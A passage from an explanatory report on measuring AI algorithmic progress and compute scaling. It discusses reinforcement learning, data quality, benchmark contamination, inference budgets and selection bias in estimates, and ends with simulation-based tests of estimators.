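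Byrnes checks his account at a small, fixed level of capability using nanochat, a language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes splits the 600-fold saving into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from chip-specific engineering and 8x from data. The split is a rough guess meant to show that his account could fit the facts, so it can't confirm it. Still, a 5x gain from learning algorithms over seven years is only 26% a year.

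Byrnes also finds the near-match with the 22,000x suspicious. Gundlach and colleagues leave out some changes that should have contributed to the measured gain, such as methods for long texts. If they still explain nearly all of it, some of their figures are presumably too high. That seems a fair criticism of the totals. Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 study, nevertheless acknowledges in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a few scale-dependent changes.

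### If compute stops growing

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare two formal models of how algorithms and compute combine. They measure capability with an index that would rise in proportion to compute if algorithms stood still, which makes it equivalent to effective compute. Call the index I, training compute F and the quality of algorithms A. The standard model is

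I = A × F

Nobody observes A directly, so analysts calculate it as I / F. Economists estimate productivity in much the same way, as the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that added capital and labour don't explain.

The second model lets algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

I = min(A, F) × F

The term min(A, F) is the smaller of A and F. Suppose F is 100 in arbitrary units and A is 10. Both models give an index of 1,000. If research raises A to 100, both give 10,000. If it raises A to 1,000, the standard model gives 100,000, but the second stays at 10,000. When compute stops growing, capability in the standard model keeps rising as long as A does, while in the second model it levels off at F².

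The second model also shows how badly the residual can mislead. If A is already above F and compute grows fivefold, the index rises 25-fold, and an analyst who divides it by F will report a fivefold improvement in algorithms that never happened. When A is below F, algorithms are the limit, and a fivefold increase in compute raises the index only fivefold. The slope of the capability score on log compute is k when algorithms are the limit and 2k when compute is the limit.

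Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that the standard model is wrong. That is a strong claim to base on extrapolations from models with under 30 million parameters, though there is a good case that savings vary with scale. The second model is deliberately extreme. The transformer already beat the LSTM in tiny runs, so its advantage didn't depend on reaching a threshold.

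Algorithmic progress might not stall if compute stayed fixed. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected large runs. With fixed compute, they could look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this response to incentives directed technical change. On this view, the historical record can't show what researchers would have found with fixed compute, because it reflects what they had reason to look for as compute grew.

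DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model from a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips, fits either reading. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model, so a shortage of chips evidently didn't prevent large reductions in training compute. But according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, DeepSeek benefited most from innovations that work best at scale.

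The choice between the two models affects what an estimate of k can tell us. Cunningham and colleagues regress the Epoch Capabilities Index on log compute and get a slope of about 6.5, or 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. They then use the same number for the response to better algorithms, which is correct in the standard model because A and F enter it in the same way. In the second model, once A exceeds F, the response to algorithms is zero however steep the slope on compute. The authors acknowledge this problem. (The slope of 6.5 is itself a pooled estimate, so it is probably too high even for compute.)

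Forethought argues that scale dependence could raise or lower a forecast of progress at fixed compute. The more obvious change is to lower it, because past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought. But if each new level of compute makes a new set of algorithms worth finding, past progress is also a weaker guide to what researchers will find at the next level. That widens the range of plausible forecasts more clearly than it shifts the central estimate.

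The policy implications are a little firmer. If most algorithmic improvements need large training runs, a legal limit on the size of runs would hold back capability for longer, and there would be less reason to restrict research as well. Restricting research while compute keeps growing would work less well. Forethought gives the example of a world that had missed the transformer. By 2026, even a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM by 100x instead of 1,000x, and researchers would almost certainly notice.

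### When the old method can never catch up

Effective compute is the amount of compute the old method would need to match the new one. Sometimes no amount is enough, and Gundlach and colleagues note that the efficiency gain may then have no defined value, because the old method would need "infinite" compute.

Suppose that an old method's loss can approach 1.9 but never reach it, and that its distance from 1.9 is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.093. Halving that distance takes about 1,700 times as much compute. If a new method improves from a loss of 2.0 to 1.95 and then to 1.925, its effective compute therefore rises about 1,700-fold at each step. Its effective compute becomes infinite at 1.9 because the old method can't reach that loss, even though nothing about the new method changes there.

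The equation C = k ln F + b hides this problem because a straight line in log compute has no ceiling. It therefore gives a finite compute estimate for any score, such as the earlier figure of about 500 times GPT-4's compute to reach GPT-5's score with the 2023 recipe. If that recipe levels off below GPT-5's score, a training run of that size would not reach it. No one has tested this by training a model with 10²⁸ FLOP.

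An effective-compute figure can lose its practical meaning even when the old method has no capability ceiling. If a new method's slope is ten times as steep as the old one's, each doubling of compute under the new method matches a 1,024-fold increase under the old one. Ten times the compute is then a ten-billion-fold rise in effective compute measured against the old method, and a tenfold rise measured against the new one. In such cases, it is more informative to report how much the new method raises capability at a fixed amount of actual compute. That gain is finite even if the old method cannot match the new one at any scale.

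## When data, reinforcement learning and inference change what compute buys

The training compute recorded for a modern model combines different kinds of training. Most of it usually goes to pretraining, the main training run, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. A growing share goes to reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to correct answers. An operation used for RL can raise capability by far more, or far less, than one used for pretraining. The slope of capability against total compute therefore changes when the shares change, even if the return to each part stays the same.

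Suppose a developer keeps pretraining compute at 10²⁵ FLOP and raises RL compute from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Total compute rises 9%, from 1.01 × 10²⁵ to 1.10 × 10²⁵. If the capability score rises by 0.23, the apparent k is 0.23 / ln 1.089, or 2.7, which is sixteen times the Llama average of 0.168. A forecaster who used this k would expect the next tenfold increase in total compute to add 6.2 points, about six times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

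Separate terms for pretraining compute, F_P, and RL compute, F_R, make the mistake visible:

C = k_P ln F_P + k_R ln F_R + b

In the example, k_R is only 0.1, because a tenfold increase in RL compute added 0.23 points and 0.23 / ln 10 ≈ 0.1. When only RL compute grows and it makes up a share s of the total, the slope on total compute is k_R / s, so a very small share gives a very large slope. The next table continues the example, with pretraining still at 10²⁵ FLOP and each tenfold increase in RL compute adding 0.23 points.

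| RL compute (FLOP) | Growth in total compute | Apparent k |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² to 10²³ | 1.009x | 26 |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 1.09x | 2.7 |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 1.8x | 0.39 |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 5.5x | 0.14 |
| 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | 9.2x | 0.10 |

The apparent k falls by a factor of about 250 even though the return to RL stays constant. A line fitted across these years would mix all five slopes.

Ho and colleagues' procedure, which holds k at 0.168, errs in the other direction. It would attribute 0.014 of the 0.23 points to the 9% rise in compute and the other 0.216 to b, which implies a 3.6x efficiency gain. But the developer may have used the same algorithm throughout and just run it for longer.

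OpenAI's first reasoning models are a real example. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Somala, Ho and Krier compare GPT-4o with o1 at its high reasoning setting. Accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5, while the additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. On Epoch AI's capability index, o1 scores 14 points higher than GPT-4o, or about 0.57 on the original scale. Dividing that by ln 1.1, for a 10% increase in compute, gives an apparent k of 6. However, outsiders can only guess that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also uses more compute per answer.

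Somala and colleagues estimate that compute for reasoning training grows about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. RL can't keep up that pace for long unless total compute grows faster. If RL starts with a 1% share of compute, two tenfold increases bring it level with pretraining, and after that total compute has to grow almost as fast as RL.

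The industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used the GPT-4o base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, 18 months of gains came from post-training and RL compute alone, and the 21 index points between GPT-4o and GPT-5 are almost no evidence about the return to a larger pretraining run.

### How pretraining changes the return to reinforcement learning

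Adding two separate terms assumes that RL brings the same gain whatever the pretraining, which is probably wrong. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where they could afford many runs and check every move. They pretrained small language models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then ran RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they fitted

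score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ F_R − log₁₀ F_ref)

L is the model's loss after pretraining, N is its number of parameters, T is its number of pretraining tokens, and F_ref is a fixed reference level of RL compute. The function f gives the score at F_ref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher at the same RL compute, and models pretrained on more games improved faster with further RL (the correlation between g and the logarithm of T was 0.84).

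In Shen and colleagues' extrapolation, the best split of a compute budget also changed with model size. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. The simple two-term equation instead gives the same best RL share at every budget, k_R / (k_P + k_R), which is 37% if k_P is 0.168 and k_R is 0.1. If a developer keeps to that split, the slope on total compute is k_P + k_R, or 0.268.

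These are small models of a board game, and the straight line in log RL compute holds only until scores begin to saturate. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern. RL steadily raised the chance of solving a puzzle at the first attempt. But for the larger models, it hardly changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and extra pretraining often helped more. An estimate of k_R therefore applies only to the kind of score it was calculated from.

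### Better text, more text and scarce text

Training data also improves over time, and by convention the gain is counted in b. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate it from other algorithmic progress. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by 12x, and better recipes reduced it by 3.7x over the same period.

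Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the gains would give 44x over the six years. But when they changed data and recipe together, the improvement was 1.57x a year, or only 15x over the same period. Measured in compute, the gains evidently overlap a good deal, so the total divides less cleanly between data and recipe than the two separate figures suggest.

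Like better algorithms, better data steepens a pooled slope, but it could raise or lower the true k. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because small models have little capacity to waste, while large ones can absorb mediocre text without much harm. If so, better data flattens the line. A possible exception in their own results is the Pile, a large and varied collection. It did worse than the much smaller OpenWebText, but they expect it to do better than OpenWebText at greater scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also cites a 2022 finding that well-chosen data can make error fall exponentially as data grows, instead of as a power law, which would make returns to scale much steeper.

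Developers have also moved away from the compute-optimal balance by training smaller models on more text, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, finds that the ratio of model size to compute-optimal size roughly halves every 15 months. Patel and Han say that frontier models are up to 100x overtrained.

The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much efficiency is lost by training a smaller model on more text. Suppose that both of its exponents are 0.3 and that a developer uses 100 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter. For the same compute, the network is then a tenth of its optimal size and the text ten times as long, which makes the reducible part of the loss 25% higher than at the optimum. A well-balanced run could reach the same loss with about 4.4 times less compute. At k = 0.168,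 the imbalance lowers capability by 0.25 points. If developers went from perfect balance to this extreme while compute grew a hundredfold, the pooled slope would come out about a third too low. In exchange, developers get a model that is cheaper to use and to train further with RL, but the slope on pretraining compute doesn't reflect that benefit.

A shortage of text also flattens the slope of capability against compute, mainly at the largest compute budgets. Once new text runs out, a developer can put more compute into a larger network or repeat the same text, but both bring diminishing returns. Strict filtering worsens the shortage because it leaves less text to repeat. Mixture-of-experts models may reach the limit sooner, according to the slides *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), which report that these models' need for text grows with all their parameters, including those inactive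 on a given token. Repeating text beyond about two passes also seems to hurt them more than other models. Machine-generated text could fill the gap, but Patel and Han didn't test whether it does.

### Training on material that resembles the test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argued in 2024 that one model can outscore another because it has had more practice at the test task, without being more capable. According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), their remedy was to train every model on the task before testing it. The 2026 paper argues that for reasoning tasks, the result depends heavily on the choice of training set. Even an official set can be unsuitable, since the one supplied with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, focuses on reading comprehension. The paper proposes a form of RL that needs no training set.

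Models can get this kind of practice even when no benchmark questions have leaked into their training data. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers trained a classifier to find documents similar to benchmark examples and kept the top 10% of the text. Models trained on that text did better on the target tasks. If developers select text this way more aggressively each year, newer models' scores rise partly because of a method that could have raised older models' scores too. Estimates of the growth of b are then too high, and a pooled slope is too steep.

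Leaked test questions are a more serious problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and one question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test, including 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 80% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. In one case it reproduced a typo from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9% of the HumanEval problems.

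The paper then marked every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place among the four models to last, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. These adjusted scores are too harsh as capability estimates, since a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. ERNIE does much better when scored only on the items it did not reproduce. It solved all of those on HumanEval, though only six were left. It answered about 97% correctly on OpenBookQA, a science test, against 98.6% on the full test, and about 87% on GSM8K, against 91%. Some of those items may have leaked without the model reproducing them, so the comparison doesn't rule out inflation, but the true inflation could be far smaller than 16.6 points.

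Recent agents also show signs of contamination. While solving 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote down apparent hidden grading rules on nine of them, and its predecessor did so on one. By contrast, *OpenGameEval* (2026) compared older and newer models on programming tasks for a game engine and found that the newer models' gains were no larger on tasks that had been public for longer, although the uncertainty interval was wide. Contamination evidently varies a great deal between developers and tests, so a uniform yearly correction would be a mistake.

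Leaked test text, like tuning to benchmarks, distorts the slope k within a model family if it helps some sizes more than others. If large models recall more of the questions, the slope is too steep. It can be too shallow once scores approach 100%, because larger models can't score much higher than a small model that has memorised the test.

### Compute that nobody counts

Epoch AI's figures add pretraining and post-training compute, weighting them equally, and leave out other uses. For a distilled model, the total includes the student's training but not the teacher's training or the compute the teacher uses to generate outputs. Somala and colleagues give the example of DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Including the teacher's training would multiply the student's total by about 34.

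Generating training data with models adds less compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating this data with GPT-4o took compute equal to about a quarter of that used for pretraining. At k = 0.168, adding 25% to F raises the capability predicted by the equation by only 0.04 points. But phi-4 may also have benefited from the much larger amount of compute used to train GPT-4o, which is far harder to account for. Developers also use models to filter text and to build practice environments for RL. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used models to generate the tools, the tasks and the grading rules.

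Reward models, which judge answers during RL, are also omitted. Training them takes compute, and so does using them to assess large numbers of attempts. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the compute used for these judgements when it compares ways to divide an RL budget. This is the right approach because a better judge can substitute for more attempts.

Distilled small models lower the estimated slope, but the other omissions can raise it. If the largest models rely most on generated data and reward models, their compute is understated and the estimated slope is too high. The omissions probably also exaggerate the growth of b in the pooled record, because later models use all these methods more.

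Adding a teacher's full training compute to every student's total would not generally work well, because a developer can use one teacher for ten students or buy access to a competitor's model for a small fee. The analyst should keep the teacher fixed when estimating what more compute would do for a student, and count the teacher's training compute once when estimating what a whole laboratory gains from more compute.

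### The break at reasoning models

The index's frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, while non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress really sped up. It compared eight shapes of trend, from a single straight line to a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each shape to the early data, predicted the later data, and repeated this as they added AI models one at a time. They judged the shapes mainly by their prediction error over the following six months.

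They did this for the capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for the first three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

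WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and RL is easiest to apply. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than the main index suggests. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend could easily go undetected.

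The two rates on the capability index don't come from a controlled comparison. The last non-reasoning model to set a record in Epoch AI's table is GPT-4.5, from February 2025. The 6-point trend therefore mostly describes 2023 and 2024, and the 14-point trend describes the period since. Anything else that changed between those periods could also explain part of the difference. Another Epoch AI analysis dates the speed-up to April 2024, before any reasoning model was available.

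Pairs of models with the same base give a better idea of what reasoning adds. The last column of the table below converts each gain into pretraining compute, using the Llama models' shared slope of 10.9 index points per tenfold increase.

| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Index scores | Gain | Equivalent pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | o1 | 129.1 to 142.7 | 13.6 | 18x |
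| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 133.1 to 139.7 | 6.6 | 4x |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 139.0 to 144.8 | 5.7 | 3x |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking | 140.6 to 146.1 | 5.5 | 3x |

The three open pairs gained about half as much as OpenAI's, though it is uncertain whether OpenAI's models share a base. An earlier estimate, cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, equated the switch to reasoning with a 10x increase in pretraining compute. The open pairs probably fall short of that partly because their "non-reasoning" versions had already had some RL training.

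Even a perfect pair can't show whether the gain comes from algorithms or compute, because developers introduced new RL methods, spent much more compute on RL, and let models write long chains of reasoning within the same few months. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that RL began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to find some correct answers by chance. Without any correct answers, the training algorithm has nothing to strengthen. On that view, earlier pretraining data also contributed to the gain. If the gain from RL depends on pretraining, as it did in the chess experiments, there is no unique way to divide it between the two.

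The older trend is just as hard to divide. At the Llama slope, fivefold growth in compute would add 7.6 index points a year, more than the entire 6-point rise among non-reasoning models. Either compute for the record-setting models of 2023 and 2024 grew more slowly than that, or the slope was lower at their level. Their developers haven't published the figures needed to tell which.

### Exchanging training for inference

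Inference compute is what a model uses to produce its answers. It is not part of F, but it raises many of the scores that go into C. Within limits, a developer can use less training compute and more inference compute to reach the same score. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that using one order of magnitude less training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. In his main example, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reach 70% on GPQA Diamond with 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP need 1.6 million. Those token counts differ by a factor of 14, though, which is 1.2 orders of magnitude, not 1.4. Both values fall within an earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude by Villalobos and Atkinson.

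One can add this to the capability equation as a term m ln I, where I is the inference compute per task. At an exchange rate of 1.2, m is 0.168 / 1.2, or 0.14, and at 1.4 it is 0.12. Ten times the inference compute then adds about 0.3 points, or roughly 7 on the index, which is at least as much as the open reasoning models gained over their counterparts. Longer answers could in principle account for all of those gains, although a model usually needs training to use the extra tokens well.

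The exchange rate is only an average over a limited range. Ruiloba Portilla found that in every period he studied, scores level off beyond some number of tokens, after which no amount of inference can replace training. He also compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which differ about ninefold in training compute. For each additional token, the larger model gained five times as much as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests. The main estimate also compares models from different developers and dates, so part of the measured effect of training compute is probably due to better algorithms.

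A limit on inference can distort trends as well as single scores. For *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran frontier models with budgets that reached or exceeded 50 million tokens per task. The best models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at an 80% success rate, rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, so the trend in time horizon for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at that budget.

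This happens largely because the tokens an agent needs rise almost in proportion to the time a person would need, so a fixed budget runs out first on the longest tasks, which only the newest models could otherwise finish. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until the budget reached 30 million tokens. If newer models also have more training compute, a low cap makes the estimate of k too small. On HealthBench, a medical test, however, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, and AISI suggests that extra inference helps most where an agent can check its own work.

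Time limits cause a similar problem. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gave agents up to 32 times the usual time on Terminal-Bench. Under the standard limit, OpenAI's models did much better in Codex, OpenAI's own software for running agents, than in a rival program, Terminus-2. Most of that gap closed with more time, so the original difference mainly reflected speed.

### Fitting the parts separately

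An equation that keeps the parts separate has the form

C = k_P ln F_P + k_R ln F_R + m ln I + b

The inference term is the easiest to estimate because outsiders can change I themselves. They can measure m directly by running one model at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. Estimating the two training terms requires developers to publish pretraining and RL compute separately, or to run experiments like those in chess. With enough data, an analyst should also let k_R depend on pretraining. Models with no RL need their own group, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.

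Without such data, a fixed inference budget at least prevents changes in I from affecting k. A single low budget would repeat AISI's problem, so it is better to compare models at several budgets and check whether their scores are still rising at the highest one. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats a success rate as a property of the model together with its tools, protocol and budget, and reports the tokens and money spent. Tokens are an imperfect unit of compute. For example, gpt-oss-120b performs about 1.4 times as many operations per token as gpt-oss-20b because more of its parameters are active.

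Fitting each period separately is the simplest remedy, and often the only practical one. An analyst can use the Llama slopes to describe pretraining before reasoning models without applying them to the total compute of a model such as o1. Reasoning models then get their own starting level and slope. This leaves fewer models in each fit and widens the interval around each slope. The boundary is also unclear because many models sold as non-reasoning have had some RL. Epoch AI's method of predicting later models from earlier ones can test whether the split helps. If two slopes predict new models no better than one, there is too little data to tell the slopes apart.

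## Testing estimators on simulated progress with known answers

One method gives a k of 0.12 and another gives 0.22, and an analyst can't check either estimate because nobody knows the true value. In a simulation, the analyst chooses the true slope, generates the record that slope would have produced, runs the estimator on this simulated record, and compares the result with the chosen slope.

Statisticians often test new methods on simulated data. *Constructing g-computation estimators* (2025), a paper on estimating the effects of treatments, simulated a study of 1,000 observations 5,000 times. In that set-up, a standard method of correcting for bias had a larger average error than an analysis with no correction, while a modified version had almost none. A single real data set could not have shown this, because the right answer would be unknown.

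### Building the invented record

A full test of an estimator of k has six steps:

1. Set the truth. For example, k is 0.17 and algorithmic quality b rises by 0.30 a year, with some variation in b between developers of the same date.
2. Let simulated developers choose their compute. Budgets might grow fivefold a year, with small models as well as large ones in every year.
3. Calculate each model's capability score, turn it into benchmark scores with the stitching equation, add noise, and give each model only some of the tests.
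4. Hide some of the compute figures and add errors to the rest.
5. Run the whole estimator on what remains, including the step that stitches the benchmarks together.
6. Repeat everything with new random draws, ideally thousands of times.

The average error, or bias, is the mean of the estimates minus the true value. Coverage is the share of the stated 95% intervals that contain the true value, which should be about 95%. If a method is meant to detect an event, such as a speed-up in progress, the analyst also simulates histories without the event and counts how often the method falsely detects one. The spread of the estimates also matters because there is only one real history, and an estimator that is right on average can still be far off in any single history.

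The number of runs limits the precision of these measures. With 5,000 runs, a coverage of 95% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. With 100 runs, the standard error is about 2 points, which is too large to tell a good interval from a slightly flawed one.

The first set of runs should contain no faults, to check that the estimator recovers 0.17 when all of its assumptions hold. After that, it is best to break one assumption at a time, because two faults can cancel. For example, better algorithms in later models steepen a pooled line and errors in the compute figures flatten it, so the estimator might return 0.17 by luck in a simulation with both.

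In step 4, a realistic simulation should hide compute figures by developer and date, because the real gaps are mostly among closed models. Hiding figures at random just makes the sample smaller. The simulation should also leave out more of the weaker models' test results. According to a reply posted under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI tends to prioritize testing frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier.

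### When compute depends on the algorithms

The simplest choice in step 2 is to let compute vary at random among developers at the same date. But real developers try their algorithms on small models before deciding how much to spend on a large one. If that decision depends on the trials, compute and algorithmic quality are correlated even within a single year, and adding the release date to the regression doesn't remove the resulting bias. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) derives the direction of this bias and simulates its size.

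Whitfill starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study that added time terms to the Chinchilla formula. One can write its equation as

loss = E + A / (q_N N)^α + B / (q_D D)^β

The two q's are productivity factors for the parameters, N, and the training tokens, D. Doubling q_D has the same effect on the loss as doubling the text. The 2024 study lets both factors grow exponentially with the date and with nothing else, which implies that every developer in a given year has equally good algorithms. Whitfill finds this hard to believe, because it would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than academic researchers. He therefore adds a term for the differences between developers:

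ln q_D = β′(Y − Y₀) + ε_D

Y is the year, Y₀ a reference year, and β′ the yearly rate of progress. The new term, ε_D, is positive for a developer that gets more out of its data than that year's trend and negative for one that gets less. It averages zero and is unrelated to the date. A similar term, ε_N, applies to parameters.

To get a formula for the bias, Whitfill drops E and the parameter term, leaving data as the only input. Taking logarithms then gives

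ln loss = ln B − β ln D − ββ′(Y − Y₀) − βε_D

An analyst can't observe ε_D, so the fitted equation lacks the last term. The analyst estimates the rate of progress β′ by dividing the coefficient on time by the coefficient on ln D. Suppose that developers with more data also tend to have better algorithms. The loss then falls for two reasons as D rises, and the regression attributes both to D. With a large sample, the result is

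estimated β = β × (1 + S / V)

where S is the covariance of ln D and ε_D, and V is the variance in ln D that release dates leave unexplained. This is the same kind of bias as in the pooled slope, but it remains after the analyst has allowed for the date. The error in the rate of progress is

estimated β′ − β′ = −(β′ + g) × S / (V + S)

where g is the yearly growth of ln D. If S is positive, progress looks too slow, and if S is negative, it looks too fast. The two errors are not symmetrical, because a negative S also shrinks the denominator. The formula for the sign requires S to be greater than −V. Below that limit, the regression would find that more data makes models worse.

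Whitfill doesn't claim to know the sign of S. It could be positive because a good data-engineering team helps with both data and algorithms, so firms with the largest datasets tend to have the best algorithms too. Funding may also make S positive, since a laboratory with impressive small models can more easily raise money for a large one.

To show why S could be negative, Whitfill imagines Anthropic and xAI competing to release the best model, with Anthropic's algorithms so much better that it can win with a modest amount of data. If Anthropic only cares about being ahead, it has no reason to use more, whereas xAI needs all the data it can get. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 may be real examples, according to a comment on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. Different companies may well follow different strategies, so the overall sign of S could change from one period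 to the next.

The simulation combines the real dataset sizes and release dates from the 2024 study with invented losses. Whitfill sets β at 0.37 and β′ at 0.45. He describes this as 45% progress a year and roughly half of what the 2024 study found. He then varies the correlation between ε_D and ln D from −1 to 1, with 1,000 runs at each value. The estimated rate of progress is 16.5% a year at a correlation of 0.5 and 93% at −0.5.

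According to a short summary of the note, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, progress in the simulation can appear up to 4x too fast or too slow. The 4x figure seems to describe an extreme case. Fitting the formula to the two results above gives a rate of about 190% a year at a correlation of −1, which is 4.2 times the true rate. At +1, the estimated rate is slightly below zero, so an analyst would conclude that algorithms had not improved.

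Whitfill warns that the size of these errors also depends on how much developers differ. He sets the standard deviation of ε_D at half the average progress since the reference year. If the average model came out six years after that year, the standard deviation would be 1.35. A developer one standard deviation above the trend would then get as much from its data as a typical developer gets from 3.9 times as much data. Gaps this large may exist, but smaller ones would produce smaller errors.

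### The ninefold overstatement

Whitfill also looks for evidence of the bias in real data. Two analyses of controlled experiments, the original Chinchilla study and a later replication, put β at around 0.37. The experiments held the algorithms fixed, so selection can't have affected the results. The 2024 study estimated a β of about 0.04 from the historical record. Since the rate of progress has β in its denominator, a β nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too high.

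The factor of nine applies to the logarithmic growth rate. Dividing that rate by nine would reduce the 2024 study's headline efficiency gain from 2.7x a year to about 1.1x, which would mean that algorithms had hardly improved. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and says the results could differ for many other reasons.

His own formulas suggest that selection can't explain the whole gap. Negative selection strong enough to cut β from 0.37 to 0.04 would also raise the estimated coefficient on time by 0.33 × g. But the estimated coefficient is only about 0.036 (a β of 0.04 times a rate of progress of about 0.9). If datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, the true coefficient would have to be negative, meaning that algorithms were getting worse. The two simulation results imply that datasets in the sample grew about 2.6x a year.

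A more mundane explanation is that the two values of β come from different equations. The Chinchilla formula includes a floor, E, the loss that no amount of training can remove, while the 2024 study's preferred equation has none. β therefore describes how fast the data term shrinks in the Chinchilla formula, but in the 2024 equation it describes how fast the whole loss shrinks, which is much slower. If the data term makes up a tenth of the loss, a β of 0.37 with a floor looks like a β of 0.037 without one.

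Leaving out the floor would shrink the coefficient on time in the same proportion, so the ratio of the two would hardly change and the rate of progress would need almost no correction. The 2024 study instead attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its data. The ninefold figure is therefore very weak evidence about the size of the selection bias, which could still be large.

### A small worked case

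The same bias affects a regression of capability scores on log compute and release date. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of real conditions. Suppose the true k is 0.17, b rises by 0.30 a year, and compute grows fivefold a year. The true efficiency gain is then exp(0.30 / 0.17), or 5.8x a year. Suppose also that among developers in the same year, the standard deviation is 0.1 for b and 1.0 for ln F.

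If the correlation between b and ln F within a year is r, the estimated slope is off by r × 0.1 / 1.0. At a correlation of +0.5, the error is 0.05 and the estimated k is 0.22. The regression then attributes too much of each year's progress to compute and too little to algorithms, so the estimated algorithmic trend falls by 0.05 × ln 5, or 0.08, to 0.22 a year. The estimated efficiency gain is exp(0.22 / 0.22), or 2.7x. The table gives the results for other correlations. Its last column shows how often the usual 95% interval for k would contain 0.17 in a sample of 100 models with no errors in their scores or compute figures.

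| Correlation of b and ln F within a year | Estimated k | Estimated growth of b per year | Estimated efficiency gain per year | Intervals for k that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 24x | Almost none |
| −0.25 | 0.145 | 0.34 | 10x | 27% |
| −0.1 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 7.2x | 83% |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 5.8x | 95% |
| +0.1 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 4.8x | 83% |
| +0.25 | 0.195 | 0.26 | 3.8x | 27% |
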